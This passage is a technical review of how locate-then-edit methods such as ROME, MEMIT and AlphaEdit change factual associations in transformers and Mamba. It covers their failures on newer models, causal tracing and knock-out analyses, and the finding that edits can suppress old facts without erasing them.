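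A model can also score high on efficacy and still be damaged. After 2,000 edits, Llama3.2-3B preferred the new object for 97 per cent of the facts, but its score on MMLU, a set of exam questions across many subjects, had dropped from 0.54 to 0.09. Consistency, which compares the text an edited model writes about a subject with reference text for the new fact, failed to reproduce even on the original models, where it was three to ten times lower than published. Suresh and Hariharan traced part of the gap to the way the code handles prompts of different lengths. After they worked around this, the unedited models scored closer to the published values, but the edited ones still wrote incoherent text. They couldn't tell whether the code or the edits caused the incoherence.

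The results beyond 2,000 edits are hard to interpret. After 5,000 edits to LLaMA3-8B, all three CounterFact scores were about 49 per cent, which suggests the model had lost its facts, yet its MMLU score had fallen only from 0.61 before editing to 0.52. After 10,000 edits, efficacy had risen again to 69 per cent, while MMLU had fallen to 0.11. GPT-J's efficacy went from 99.8 per cent to 48.3 and then to 97.8. Suresh and Hariharan leave open whether this recovery is real. A fault in the test at 5,000 edits seems more likely than the model regaining thousands of lost edits while receiving thousands more.

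Single edits work more consistently across models, at least when the models are similar. Yang and colleagues tested a refined version of ROME on CounterFact, making one edit at a time and letting the models generate their answers freely. The edits succeeded in 84 to 88 per cent of cases on Llama-2, Mistral and Llama-3. The team had to leave MEND out of the Llama-3 tests because it was incompatible with that model's architecture.

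### What went wrong on Phi-3 and Gemma-2

Phi-3 scored close to chance even before editing. Given "The capital of France is", the unedited model assigned a probability of 0.00014 to "Paris" and 0.00017 to "Berlin". Suresh and Hariharan checked the tokenisation, the positions at which the code reads probabilities and the names of the edited matrices, and found no errors. The model also wrote fluent and factually sensible text. The test couldn't detect the knowledge the model already had, so an efficacy near 50 per cent is little evidence for or against AlphaEdit.

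The failure may come from the way the test splits words. The tokenizer turned "Paris" into two tokens. If the first is only a leading space, then "Paris" and "Berlin" begin with the same token, which the model would rarely produce at that point, so both cities would get low, similar scores. Suresh and Hariharan raise another possibility, that Phi-3's training as a chat assistant makes it less likely to complete bare sentences, and suggest testing it with conversational prompts.

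Their architectural explanation is that Phi-3 stores the query, key and value projections of attention as one fused matrix, and likewise two of the three matrices in each MLP. They propose that this changes the geometry of the activations, so that the usual rules for finding a fact identify the wrong location. They didn't test this, and it seems unlikely. Multiplying a vector by two stacked matrices gives the same numbers as multiplying by each separately, so fusing only changes how the weights are stored. The output projection that AlphaEdit edits is still a separate matrix in Phi-3.

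Gemma-2 presented a real measurement error. Its tokenizer puts a start-of-text token in front of every string, so the code was scoring that token instead of the answer. With the error corrected, the unedited model gave "Paris" a probability of 0.20 and "Berlin" 0.0001, but editing still failed. Suresh and Hariharan attribute this to a normalisation step (RMSNorm) that Gemma-2 applies to the MLP's output before adding it to the residual stream:

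$$h \leftarrow h + \mathrm{RMSNorm}(Wk).$$

RMSNorm divides a vector by the root mean square of its entries and then multiplies each entry by a learned constant. This breaks assumption 1, because the change we want in the stream is no longer the same as the change we need in the value. In the toy example from the first section, the edit changed the output from $(1, 1)$ to $(3, 1)$. Ignoring the learned constants, RMSNorm leaves $(1, 1)$ unchanged but turns $(3, 1)$ into about $(1.34, 0.45)$. The edit therefore adds about $(0.34, -0.55)$ to the stream instead of $(2, 0)$, so most of the intended change is lost, and the second entry, which should have stayed the same, moves further than the first.

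An edit that leaves $Wk$ unchanged for an old key also leaves the normalised output unchanged. Suresh and Hariharan's further suggestion that the norm undermines AlphaEdit's protection of old keys therefore doesn't follow. The norm disturbs what the edit writes for the new fact, and it affects old facts only to the extent that their protection was already imperfect.

They argued for this explanation from the equations but did not test it experimentally. A direct test would be to search for the value at the output projection itself, with the norm included, much as Bau and colleagues did for image generators whose layers contain normalisation. If AlphaEdit then worked on Gemma-2, the norm would be the main cause.

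Results on another model, OLMo-2, suggest that the mismatch can't be the whole cause. OLMo-2 also normalises each MLP's output before adding it to the stream, but *Moir* (Kwon, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports that MEMIT wrote 2,000 CounterFact facts into the model with 96 per cent efficacy. MEMIT and AlphaEdit choose their target values in the same way, so a mismatch that made edits fail should have affected both.

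More mundane differences could also matter, such as how the layers were chosen. For the newer models, Suresh and Hariharan picked layers by a rule of thumb, usually between 15 and 30 per cent of the way through the network. AlphaEdit's eigenvalue cut-off is another possible factor, because the effect of a given value depends on how large a model's keys are. Kwon and colleagues chose the cut-off separately for each model, from values between 0.0005 and 0.02. Suresh and Hariharan also acknowledge that Gemma-2's low scores before editing may mean its knowledge is easier to disrupt.

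### Key statistics from the wrong text

An edit can succeed in a newer model and still ruin its other abilities. Editing methods usually estimate the key covariance from Wikipedia, but many newer models have had extensive training on code, mathematics and instructions. If the directions that arithmetic depends on are rarely active in Wikipedia text, the covariance places little penalty on weight changes along them, and edits concentrate there. This would violate assumption 5, that the measured key statistics match those in actual use. CounterFact's specificity score can't detect the problem because it only tests similar facts.

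Kwon and colleagues estimated the covariance from the model's own text instead. They generated 100,000 samples per model, each starting with one random token followed by at most 256 more, and recorded the keys. Without the random token, instruction-tuned models tend to produce assistant-like openings such as "Certainly!". They left the rest of the editing method unchanged.

The largest difference was on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics word problems. After 20,000 AlphaEdit edits applied as one batch, Qwen3-8B scored 79.9 per cent with statistics from its own text and 10.9 per cent with Wikipedia statistics. (Elsewhere the paper gives 78 and 6 per cent for AlphaEdit batch editing.) After 5,000 edits applied one after another, the same model scored 56.6 and 0.2 per cent. Scores on general-knowledge tests changed much less, and the edits worked about as well with either source of text.

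OLMo-2's pretraining data are public, so the cause can be examined more closely. After 2,000 MEMIT edits, GSM8K accuracy was 35.2 per cent with the usual Wikipedia statistics and 48.5 per cent with statistics from the actual pretraining mixture, though generalization dropped from 44.3 to 38.6 per cent. This supports the explanation for mathematics, but the evidence for code is weaker. Accuracy on HumanEval, a programming test, rose from 14.0 to 23.8 per cent with the pretraining mixture, but it also rose to 23.2 per cent with a different sample of Wikipedia. That sample contains hardly any code, so covering more kinds of text can't explain the second improvement.

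Better statistics also don't make AlphaEdit's protection exact. Liu, Liu and Li (2026), in *BetaEdit*, measured how far the outputs for preserved keys moved over 2,000 sequential edits to LLaMA3-8B. In theory they shouldn't have moved at all, but the drift kept growing and was often larger than with MEMIT, which makes no such guarantee. The eigenvalue cut-off causes this by letting edits use directions that ordinary text uses a little, so each edit slightly disturbs the old outputs. Their remedy restores MEMIT's penalty for disturbing old keys inside the projected space, and periodically recomputes the projection so that it also covers the facts already edited.

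### Different families, different places of recall

Locate-then-edit methods change MLPs because causal tracing on GPT models suggested that facts are recalled there. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (Choe, Cho et al., 2025) repeated the analysis on 17 models, using 100 facts that each model could already recall. It ran three tests at the subject's last token. The first, ordinary causal tracing, restores a clean vector during a noisy run and measures how far the correct answer's probability recovers. The second, severing, does the same but holds the attention or MLP output at its value from the noisy run, and measures how much of the recovery disappears. The third sets the attention or MLP outputs to zero in five consecutive layers and counts how many of the model's 50 most likely tokens still relate to the subject.

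| Model | Tracing points to | Recovery lost by severing attention (%) | Recovery lost by severing the MLP (%) | Zeroing causes a large drop in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | Early MLPs | 31 | 70 | Early MLPs |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | Early MLPs | 11 | 89 | Early MLPs |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Early attention | 8 | 84 | Early attention |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Early attention | 0 | 84 | Early attention |

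Tracing and zeroing suggest that both Qwen and this DeepSeek model recall facts through early attention layers. The DeepSeek model's developers made it by training a Qwen model on DeepSeek-R1's outputs. Severing contradicts this result, because in that test the MLPs mattered most in all four models. Choe and colleagues trust zeroing more because, they argue, information can reach the answer by other routes when one attention layer is severed. Their argument is reasonable, but it leaves the conclusion about Qwen dependent on which test one believes.

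Testing more models also makes it harder to divide them by family. When Choe and colleagues zeroed layers in LLaMA-3.2-3B, it behaved like Qwen, and across the Qwen family tracing pointed to both MLPs and attention. The pattern in Qwen2.5-1.5B persisted when every subject was a single token. MLP width, attention head count, attention type, tokenizer and vocabulary size each failed to explain the difference between models.

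Choe and colleagues recommend that editors target attention in Qwen models, but they made no edits themselves. The AlphaEdit results don't suggest this is necessary. MLP edits to Qwen2.5-3B, from the family that seems to recall facts through attention, had nearly perfect efficacy on CounterFact with little loss of specificity, and those to LLaMA-3.2-3B reached 97 per cent efficacy. An edit can evidently override a fact even when it is made outside the main site of recall.

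Hase, Bansal and colleagues had already questioned the link between location and editing in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023). They found that the layer causal tracing picks out is often not the best one to edit. The two procedures ask for different things. Tracing looks for a vector that carries the answer when the rest of the input is corrupted, while an editor needs a matrix from which a new signal can reach the output and outweigh the old one. Several layers might meet the second requirement, including some that contribute little to normal recall. (Researchers have asked the same question of Mamba.)

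Editing methods succeed at quite different depths. Kwon and colleagues used causal tracing to choose layers 12 to 17 of Qwen3-8B, while Liu and colleagues edited layers 4 to 8 of Qwen3-4B for *BetaEdit*, the same layers they used for LLaMA3. When an edit fails on a new model, trying other layers is therefore more informative than running another trace.

### Edits that suppress the old fact

If an edit can override a fact somewhere other than its main site of recall, the old fact may survive. *One Mask to Rule Them All* (Holmov, Youssef and colleagues, 2026) looked for surviving facts by trying to undo edits. The method trains a binary mask that sets a small share of the weights in the edited matrix to zero. Training rewarded masks that made the model rank the original object above the new one again, limited how many weights the mask could remove, and penalised other changes in the output.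 A single mask had to work for thousands of edits, each with its own edited matrix, so it could not just memorise the corrections.

They trained the masks on 3,000 CounterFact edits and tested them on 1,700 others from the same ten relations. Each mask reversed more than 80 per cent of the training edits and, on average, more than 70 per cent of the unseen ones. The table gives the share of edits for which the masked model again preferred the original object.

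| Method and model | Weights removed (%) | Training edits reversed (%) | Test edits reversed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME, GPT-2 XL | 10.0 | 83 | 82 |
| ROME, LLaMA-3.2-3B | 10.0 | 90 | 79 |
| ROME, Qwen2.5-7B | 15.3 | 87 | 68 |
| MEMIT, GPT-2 XL | 4.5 | 82 | 74 |
| MEMIT, LLaMA-3.2-3B | 8.8 | 87 | 78 |
| MEMIT, Qwen2.5-7B | 7.9 | 88 | 70 |

On 60 to 78 per cent of the edits that weren't used to train the mask, the masked model's top prediction matched the original model's. This is stronger evidence of recovery than a preference for the original object over the new one, which is a fairly weak test. Because the mask wasn't trained on these facts, the information must have survived somewhere in the network, though not necessarily in the edited matrix. The mask removes whole weights, not just the changes an edit made to them, and other layers may have supplied the old answer once the edited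 layer no longer overrode it.

To see how the edits worked, Holmov and colleagues measured how much each layer added to the score of the predicted object in GPT-2 XL and LLaMA-3.2. In GPT-2 XL, a ROME edit raised the edited layer's contribution from 0.13 to 4.55, and later attention layers then contributed much more than usual. In LLaMA-3.2, the edited layer changed only modestly, but attention contributions rose sharply at layers 19 to 21. The later MLPs in both models behaved much as before. The mask greatly reduced the excess attention in GPT-2 XL and eliminated it in LLaMA-3.2. They conclude that edits succeed by drawing attention to a strong new signal, which keeps the old fact from reaching the output.

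Applying the mask during editing also cut ROME's success rate from 98 to 38 per cent, so ROME relies heavily on the weights that the mask removes. The role of attention is less certain, because the mask acts on the edited MLP and would remove any later effect of the edit, whether or not that effect made the edit work. A better test would block the excess attention directly and leave the edited weights unchanged. Holmov and colleagues also did not apply the mask to AlphaEdit, so its edits may behave differently.

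The mechanism is not settled, but the reversals show that an edit can succeed without overwriting the stored fact. This may explain why edited models often fail to reason from a new fact, since the knowledge connected to the old one is still in place. Suppressing the old fact may be enough to correct an outdated answer, but not to remove private data, because someone with access to the weights could train a mask on edits to other facts and use it to recover the original answer.

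## Rank-one fact editing in Mamba

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (Sen Sharma, Atkinson and Bau, 2024) used ROME to change facts in Mamba, a language model that has neither attention nor MLPs and so has no exact counterpart to the matrix ROME changes in GPT-2. It appears to be the first locate-then-edit study of a recurrent language model. The study used Mamba-2.8b, then the largest Mamba model at 2.8 billion parameters, and ran most of the same experiments on Pythia-2.8b, a transformer of about the same size. Both models were trained on the Pile, a public text collection, so a large difference between them would more likely come from the design than from the data.

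### The Mamba block

Mamba gives the jobs of attention and the MLP to a single kind of block and stacks 64 of these blocks along a residual stream. If $h_i$ is the residual vector of token $i$ as it enters a block, the block computes

$$\begin{aligned}
a_i &= W_a h_i \\
c_i &= \mathrm{SiLU}(\mathrm{Conv}(a_{i-3}, \dots, a_i)) \\
s_i &= \mathrm{SSM}(c_1, \dots, c_i) \\
g_i &= \mathrm{SiLU}(W_g h_i) \\
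o_i &= W_o\,(s_i \otimes g_i)
\end{aligned}$$

and adds $o_i$ to the residual stream. SiLU is a smooth nonlinear function that leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and pushes large negative ones towards zero. The symbol $\otimes$ means multiplying two vectors entry by entry. $W_a$ and $W_g$ each turn a vector of $d$ numbers into one of $2d$, and $W_o$ turns $2d$ numbers back into $d$.

The token's vector takes two routes through the block. On the first, $W_a$ projects it, a short convolution mixes it with the three tokens before it, and the selective SSM brings in information from all the earlier text. For each entry of $c_i$, the SSM keeps a small state $z$ and updates it by

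$$z_i = A_i z_{i-1} + B_i c_i, \qquad s_i = Q_i z_i.$$

Here $s_i$ is what the layer reads out of the state, not the state itself. "Selective" means that $A_i$, $B_i$ and $Q_i$ depend on the current token, so the layer can vary how much of its past it keeps at each token. On the second route, $W_g$ computes a gate from the current token alone, which scales each entry of $s_i$ up or down.

The convolution and the SSM do roughly what attention does in a transformer, while the gate and $W_o$ act on one token at a time, as an MLP does. But the two routes meet before $W_o$, so it handles the output of both. An editor therefore has three large matrices to choose from and no obvious reason to prefer one.

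### Where Mamba recalls a fact

Sen Sharma and colleagues used activation patching to find out which parts of the network matter. Like the causal tracing behind ROME, this method compares a clean run, a corrupted run and a patched run, but it corrupts the prompt by swapping in a different subject instead of adding noise. For example, the model completes "Michael Jordan professionally played" with "basketball" in the clean run, and with "soccer" in the corrupted run, where Pelé is the subject. In the patched run, the model processes the Pelé prompt again, but one internal vector is replaced with its counterpart from the clean run.

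The measure is the indirect effect, the fraction of the lost probability that the patch brings back:

$$\mathrm{IE} = \frac{p_{\text{patched}}(o) - p_{\text{corrupted}}(o)}{p_{\text{clean}}(o) - p_{\text{corrupted}}(o)},$$

where $o$ is the clean run's answer. If "basketball" has a probability of 0.80 in the clean run, 0.05 in the corrupted run and 0.50 after the patch, the indirect effect is 0.45/0.75, or 0.6. Swapping in a real subject avoids feeding the model vectors that no text would produce. But because Meng and colleagues used noise and reported percentage points, one can't compare the sizes of the effects in the two studies directly.

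Sen Sharma and colleagues averaged the effect over 400 facts from six relations, including the capital of a country, the sport of an athlete and the headquarters of a company. Patching the residual stream had a strong effect at two sites. The late site was in the later layers at the last token of the prompt, which is unsurprising because a vector just below the output already reflects most of the clean run's computation. The early site was in the middle layers at the last token of the subject, where Meng and colleagues had also found one in GPT models. Patching there strongly affects the answer even though Mamba has read only the subject by that point.

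To find which component produced the early site, Sen Sharma and colleagues restored $s$, $g$ or $o$ in ten neighbouring layers at a time. The SSM output $s$ had its main effect in later layers at the last token of the prompt, as attention does in GPT models. The block output $o$ had strong effects at both sites. The gate $g$ had more effect at the early site than at the late one, but its effects were very weak everywhere. No component of Mamba had a strong effect only at the early site, whereas in Pythia the MLP outputs had a clear effect there and almost none at the late site, which makes the MLP an easy choice for editing.

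### Blocking one path at a time

Patching a component shows what it can restore, but not how much the model depends on it. To test that dependence, Sen Sharma and colleagues restored the clean residual vector for one token at one layer while holding one component at its corrupted value for that token in every layer. If the recovery shrinks much, most of it was passing through the blocked component.

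Blocking any of the three at the subject's last token substantially reduced the recovery when the restored vector came from before layer 27 or 28. Blocking $o$ reduced it most, followed by $g$ and then $s$. At the prompt's last token, blocking $o$ or $s$ mattered most in layers 47 to 50. Up to about layer 46, the residual vector mattered at the subject's last token and hardly at all at the end of the prompt. After that layer, restoring the vector at the end of the prompt recovered the answer almost completely. This shift was abrupt, more so than in Pythia.

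Sen Sharma and colleagues take the large effect of blocking $o$ as a sign that $W_o$ has an important role in recall. But $o$ is computed from $s$ and $g$, so blocking it blocks both of them too. To correct for this, they subtracted the separate effects of $s$ and $g$ from the effect of $o$, and found that a clear effect remained at the early site. However, $s$ and $g$ are multiplied together, so their effects don't add up. If an entry is 1 in both $s$ and $g$ in the clean run and 0 in both in the corrupted run, restoring either alone gives 0 and restoring both gives 1. Subtracting the separate effects would then attribute the whole effect to $W_o$, even though $W_o$ is the same matrix in every run. The effect that remained after subtraction could just as well come from $s$ and $g$ acting together.

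So the patching experiments are good evidence about which layers and tokens matter, but weaker evidence about which matrix to edit, and choosing one requires trying the edits.

### Writing a fact into each matrix

Hase and colleagues had found that the layer identified by tracing in transformers is often not the best one to edit. Sen Sharma and colleagues therefore applied ROME to $W_a$, $W_g$ and $W_o$ separately, testing each matrix across the layers.

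Suppose the edit should make the model complete "Emmanuel Macron is the President of" with "England". ROME finds the key and value at the last token of "Emmanuel Macron" and computes the rank-one change as it does in a transformer, with the chosen matrix in place of the MLP's output projection. But the key and value represent different things depending on which matrix is edited.

With $W_o$, the key is the product $s_i \otimes g_i$ and the value is the vector that the block adds to the residual stream. This is the closest match to the edit in a transformer, and it satisfies the assumption that a block's output is added linearly. The key also has $2d$ entries, twice as many as the other two matrices' keys, which may make subjects easier to distinguish.

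For an edit to $W_g$, the key is $h_i$ and the value is the gate before its nonlinear function. The new gate can only rescale the SSM output $s_i$, so an entry that is zero stays zero. But the change stays within the current token until the next block, because the gate doesn't feed into the convolution or the SSM.

With $W_a$, the key is again $h_i$, but the new value passes through the convolution and then into the recurrent state. The convolution also carries it to the next three tokens. Because $A_i$, $B_i$ and $Q_i$ depend on the SSM's input, the edit can change how much of the past the state keeps as well as what it stores. The gradient search accounts for these effects, but only on the prompts it uses.

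A small example shows why the gate might be a less reliable place to edit. Let $W_o$ be the 2×2 identity matrix, $s = (2, 0.5)$ and $g = (1, 1)$, so the block outputs $(2, 0.5)$. The edit should raise the second entry by 1. Editing $W_g$ can do this by raising the second gate from 1 to 3. Suppose that in a reworded prompt the same subject gives $s = (2, 0.1)$, while the key for $W_g$ is unchanged. The edited gate then raises the second entry from 0.1 to 0.3, an increase of 0.2. An edit to $W_o$ (with the identity as key covariance) adds 1 to the second entry for the original key $(2, 0.5)$, and still adds $4.05/4.25$, or about 0.95, for the new key $(2, 0.1)$. The numbers are invented, but the effect of a gate edit does depend on the surrounding text, because the edit changes a multiplier on a signal that varies with that text.

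### What the layer sweep found

Sen Sharma and colleagues ran the test on the first 2,000 records of CounterFact and measured efficacy, generalization and specificity, as is usual. They also combined the three into one score using the harmonic mean, which stays low if any one of them is low. For example, scores of 100, 100 and 10 have an average of 70 but a harmonic mean of 25. For comparison, ROME's results on GPT-2 XL combine to about 89.

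The paper plots these scores by layer but doesn't tabulate them, so the shapes of the curves can be compared more reliably than their exact values. All three matrices reached high scores over a range of early to middle layers, but some did so more reliably than others.

| Matrix | What the new value controls | Result across layers |
|---|---|---|
| $W_o$ | The vector added to the residual stream | Best overall score and generalization, with competitive specificity; score and generalization fall after layer 43 |
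| $W_g$ | How much of each entry of $s_i$ gets through | High scores in many layers, but sudden drops in efficacy and generalization at some middle layers; score and generalization fall after layer 43 |
| $W_a$ | What enters the convolution and the SSM | High scores in a range of layers, but poor generalization in early ones |

Editing $W_g$ gave erratic results, although the gate had looked like a natural candidate. Its effect, though weak, was concentrated at the subject's last token, and like a transformer's MLP, it reaches other tokens only through the residual stream. On the project's web page, Sen Sharma and colleagues call $W_g$ unpredictable after layer 30, but they don't explain the sudden drops. The gate's dependence on $s_i$ could explain them if the SSM output varies more between prompts in some layers than in others. One could check this by measuring that variation in each layer.

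The drop after layer 43 fits the patching results. In a separate experiment, Sen Sharma and colleagues found that layers 43 to 48 carry information about the subject to later tokens. An edit at the subject's last token has to be in place before that happens. A change to $W_o$ or $W_g$ passes from the block into the residual stream at the subject's token, so a later block has to carry it to the end of the prompt. A change to $W_a$ enters the recurrent state within the same block. This difference may be why the paper reports the drop for $W_o$ and $W_g$ but not for $W_a$.

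Locating a fact in Mamba was therefore only a rough guide to editing it. Tracing identified the right token and the depth at which edits stop working. It didn't single out one good layer, since many layers worked, and its evidence for editing $W_o$ rather than the other matrices was ambiguous. In this respect, Mamba resembles the transformers that Hase and colleagues studied.

Sen Sharma and colleagues made their edits one at a time, so the results don't show whether Mamba would still work after hundreds of edits in a row, the condition under which ROME damages transformers most. They also don't report a test in which the edited model writes its answers freely, which Yang and colleagues found much harder to pass in transformers. The study does show that a rank-one change to a matrix outside any MLP can override a fact without a large effect on similar subjects, so the kind of key-value behaviour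 ROME relies on is evidently not unique to the MLP.

### How the answer is read out

An edit at the subject's last token works only if the rest of the network can turn the new vector there into the new answer. Sen Sharma and colleagues examined this step with a test that Hernandez and colleagues had designed for transformers in 2023. The idea is that for a given relation, such as "plays the sport", everything the model does between the subject's vector $h$ and the answer might be close to a single linear map:

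$$F(h) \approx \beta J h + b.$$

Here $J$ is the model's matrix of derivatives, averaged over five example facts and reduced to a lower rank; $b$ is the average remainder; and $\beta$ is a scaling factor. A grid search sets the rank, the scaling factor and the layer from which to take $h$. The test then replaces the model's own computation with this formula and measures faithfulness, the share of answers that are still right.

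Faithfulness was above 50 per cent for 10 of 26 factual relations in Mamba-2.8b and 11 of 26 in Pythia-2.8b. Both models did badly on relations with many possible answers. For some relations, a simple linear step extracts the answer from the subject's vector, but for most, no such step was found. The 50 per cent cut-off is arbitrary, but the two models' results are clearly similar.

This result has limited bearing on editing, because ROME searches for a separate value for each fact and so doesn't assume a linear readout. If it did, it could hardly have scored well on CounterFact in models where most relations fail the linear test. The result does show that Mamba's recall resembles a transformer's in how it extracts an answer, as well as in where it does so.

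### Following information without attention

In a transformer, one can test whether a token's information reaches a later token directly by blocking the attention between them, an experiment known as attention knock-out. Mamba has no attention weights to block. The SSM's updates are linear in $c$ once $A_i$, $B_i$ and $Q_i$ are fixed, however, so its output is a sum of contributions from all the tokens so far. The contribution of token $k$ to token $q$ is

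$$Q_q\,(A_q A_{q-1} \cdots A_{k+1})\,B_k\,c_k,$$

and one can calculate this term exactly and subtract it.

Sen Sharma and colleagues tried this and found that Mamba could often still use information from token $k$, because the convolution has already mixed $a_k$ into $c_{k+1}$, $c_{k+2}$ and $c_{k+3}$, which carry the same information to token $q$. With a linear convolution alone, one could subtract the leaked part as well, but the SiLU function that follows makes it hard to separate out.

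They settled for replacing a chosen token's $a_k$ with its average over 10,000 tokens of Wikipedia text, which cuts the token off from every later token instead of just one. They did this in ten layers at a time for 700 facts. Blocking the tokens outside the subject, which express the relation, in the early middle layers lowered the probability of the right answer by up to 50 per cent. Blocking the subject's tokens lowered it in the earliest layers, where the model presumably assembles a name made of several tokens, and again in layers 43 to 48, where the subject's information moves on towards the answer. When they blocked only the subject's last token, the probability also dipped around layers 20 and 21. They suggest that Mamba needs to have recognised the full subject by then to retrieve facts about it.

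Endy, Grosbard and colleagues (2025), in *Mamba Knockout for Unraveling Factual Information Flow*, returned to the more precise method. Across nine neighbouring layers, they set the term for a pair of tokens to zero, which removes the same contribution that Sen Sharma and colleagues had subtracted. They tested Mamba-1 (the version that Sen Sharma and colleagues edited), its successor Mamba-2, the 7-billion-parameter Falcon-Mamba and GPT-2 on 672 CounterFact facts that all the models answered correctly. In every model, cutting the last token off from the subject in layers somewhat past the middle markedly lowered the probability of the right answer. The pattern held across several sizes of both Mamba versions.

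The two groups disagree about whether fine-grained knock-out works in Mamba, but their findings are compatible. Because some information leaks through the convolution, the knock-out doesn't remove all of it. A clear drop in accuracy is still evidence that some information travelled by the blocked path, and the model's true dependence on that path is probably larger than measured. Endy and colleagues note that their method can't explain the role of the convolution or the gate.

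Endy and colleagues also found that GPT-2, unlike the Mamba models, depended heavily on the first token of the prompt, whatever it was. GPT-2 drew on the relation's tokens in its earliest layers, while the Mamba models did so in late ones. The Mamba result seems to conflict with the drop that Sen Sharma and colleagues saw in the early middle layers, but they cut the relation's tokens off from all later tokens, while Endy and colleagues cut them off only from the last one. Mamba may combine information from the relation's tokens in earlier layers and pass it to the last token in later ones.

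When Endy and colleagues blocked the last token's contribution to itself in the final nine layers of the SSM in Mamba-1 and Falcon-Mamba, the probability of the right answer rose to nearly 1, no matter how low it had been. They have no explanation for this. Removing information shouldn't normally make a model almost certain of the right answer, so the intervention must be doing something else in this case, which is a reason to be cautious about the method.

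Endy and colleagues then separated the SSM's channels by how fast their state decays. They write the decay as $A_i = \bar{A}^{\Delta_i}$, where $\bar{A}$ is fixed by the weights and $\Delta_i$ depends on the token. A channel with $\bar{A}$ near 1 retains information for a long time, while one with $\bar{A}$ near 0 loses it almost at once. Knocking out only the slowest third of channels between the subject and the last token had nearly the same effect as knocking out all of them, while knocking out the fastest third had little effect. This is expected if information about the subject has to remain in the state for several tokens. It also suggests that an edit to $W_a$ would have to reach the slow channels to change the answer much. They propose using such results to choose where to edit, but they made no edits.

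### Does reading order cause the localization?

Sen Sharma and colleagues offer a conjecture about why two such different designs recall facts in the same place. A model that processes text from left to right can't identify the subject before its last token, and it may need the subject's attributes at any time from that token on. Training would therefore push any such model to recognise the subject at its last token. If the conjecture is right, future designs that predict text in this order should show the same localization, and editors could keep using the subject's last token as the source of the key.

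The argument is plausible, and it explains the choice of token better than the choice of layer. But their evidence comes from one pair of models. Both read from left to right, but both also add the output of many layers to a residual stream and learned from the same text, and either of these could contribute to the pattern. Endy and colleagues extend the comparison to Mamba-2 and Falcon-Mamba, but all of these models also read from left to right, so comparing them can't separate the possible causes.

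A proper test of whether reading order alone causes the early and late sites needs a model that can use the words after a gap as well as those before it. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports both sites in such models. This is evidence against reading order as the only cause, although at least one of the models started from the weights of an ordinary left-to-right model.

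### MEMIT in Mamba and the cost of larger changes

The only larger set of edits to Mamba came from a study of why editing harms models. In *Representation Shattering in Transformers*, Nishi, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) suspected that an edit can break the geometry in which a model arranges related concepts, an effect they call representation shattering. In many language models, for example, the vectors for the twelve months form a ring. If the model uses that ring to work out which month comes eight months after January, an edit that distorts the ring could damage answers it was not meant to change.

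They measure it by comparing distances. Let $D_0$ be the table of distances between the vectors of all the concepts before the edit, and $D_*$ the same table afterwards. The distortion is

$$R = \frac{\lVert D_* - D_0 \rVert_F}{\lVert D_0 \rVert_F},$$

where the norm is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. $R$ is zero if all the distances stay the same. A toy case with three points on a line at 0, 1 and 2 gives a feel for it. If an edit moves the last point to 3, two of the three distances grow by 1, and $R$ is $\sqrt{2/6}$, or about 0.58.

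Their main experiments used small transformers trained from scratch on an artificial world of 2,048 entities arranged in rings. Each edit replaced an entity's true neighbour with a false one, one to four steps away from the truth. With MEMIT, the average distortion on the edited ring rose from 1.89 when the false answer was one step away to 8.58 at two steps, then levelled off, with 9.32 at three and 8.78 at four. Accuracy on facts that the method was supposed to protect fell by 1.8 percentage points at one step and by 48.7 at two. ROME caused more distortion than MEMIT, and AlphaEdit slightly less.

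Nishi and colleagues tested edits to pretrained models using facts about the order of the months. They took prompts of the form "January is followed eight months later by the month of" and changed the answer to a month one, two or three months earlier than the correct one. Twelve starting months and three intervals (eight, nine and ten months) gave 36 edits for each size of change, which they applied with MEMIT in successive batches of four. In Llama 3 8B Instruct, larger changes distorted the model's ring-shaped representation of the months more and lowered its score on MMLU-Redux, a corrected set of exam questions.

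They then repeated the edits on Mamba-2.8B, adapting MEMIT as Sen Sharma and colleagues had adapted ROME. Mamba's blocks add to a residual stream, so MEMIT can spread a change over several of them, as it does in a transformer. The ring of months became visible at layer 38 of 64 in Mamba and layer 19 of 32 in Llama, the same relative depth. As in Llama, the ring in Mamba broke up more when the false answers were further from the truth.

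The distortion looks like a side effect of the edits rather than the expected result of making larger changes to the answers. For each size of change, all 36 edits shifted the answer by the same number of months, and moving every answer by the same number of places on a regular ring leaves the distances between them unchanged. A model that had simply learned to count two months fewer would therefore show little distortion by this measure. The result is at least consistent with the idea that fact edits disturb recurrent models and transformers in similar ways.

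It is unclear how much the editing harmed Mamba. Nishi and colleagues could not run MMLU-Redux on Mamba-2.8B, because it isn't trained to follow instructions, and they report only the geometry for it. They give no success rate, so the experiment doesn't show that MEMIT reliably wrote the false months into Mamba. The experiment also used only 36 related edits, far fewer than the thousands of unrelated edits that MEMIT has handled in transformers.

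### Other recurrent models

Nobody seems to have published ROME or MEMIT edits to Mamba-2, Mamba-3 or RWKV, another family of recurrent language models. In related work on these designs, researchers read or steer activations without changing the weights. Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024), in *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*, applied three such techniques to Mamba and RWKV: steering, reading the developing prediction from the middle layers, and recovering correct answers from models trained to give false ones. Most of them worked, and some worked better when modified to use the recurrent state.

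*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, is more cautious, warning that many techniques do not apply directly to Mamba and RWKV and that how recurrent states store and update information is an open question. ROME's success in Mamba doesn't contradict this, because the best edits were to $W_o$, which acts after the recurrence and adds its output to an ordinary residual stream. An editor could therefore treat the SSM as a fixed component without knowing how its state stores information. By the same reasoning, ROME ought to work in Mamba-2 and RWKV wherever an output projection feeds the residual stream in the same way. The knock-out results for Mamba-2, which show the subject's information reaching the last token at a similar depth, suggest which layers to try first.

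## Which parameters of a state-space model can take an edit

Sen Sharma and colleagues edited Mamba's three large projections, $W_a$, $W_g$ and $W_o$. A Mamba layer also has smaller sets of parameters that determine what enters the recurrent state, how long it stays there and what the layer reads out. Nobody seems to have published a closed-form edit to any of these. The layer's arithmetic gives a fair idea of which could take such an edit, and fine-tuning studies provide some indirect evidence.

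### What each parameter multiplies

A rank-one edit needs a parameter that multiplies an input vector, because that vector serves as the key that confines the edit to one subject. The parameter's output must also be simple enough for an editor to work out which value would produce the new fact.

Galim, Kang and colleagues (2024), in *Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning of State Space Models*, set out how Mamba computes the quantities that control its state. With the decay written in the logarithmic form that Mamba's code stores, they are

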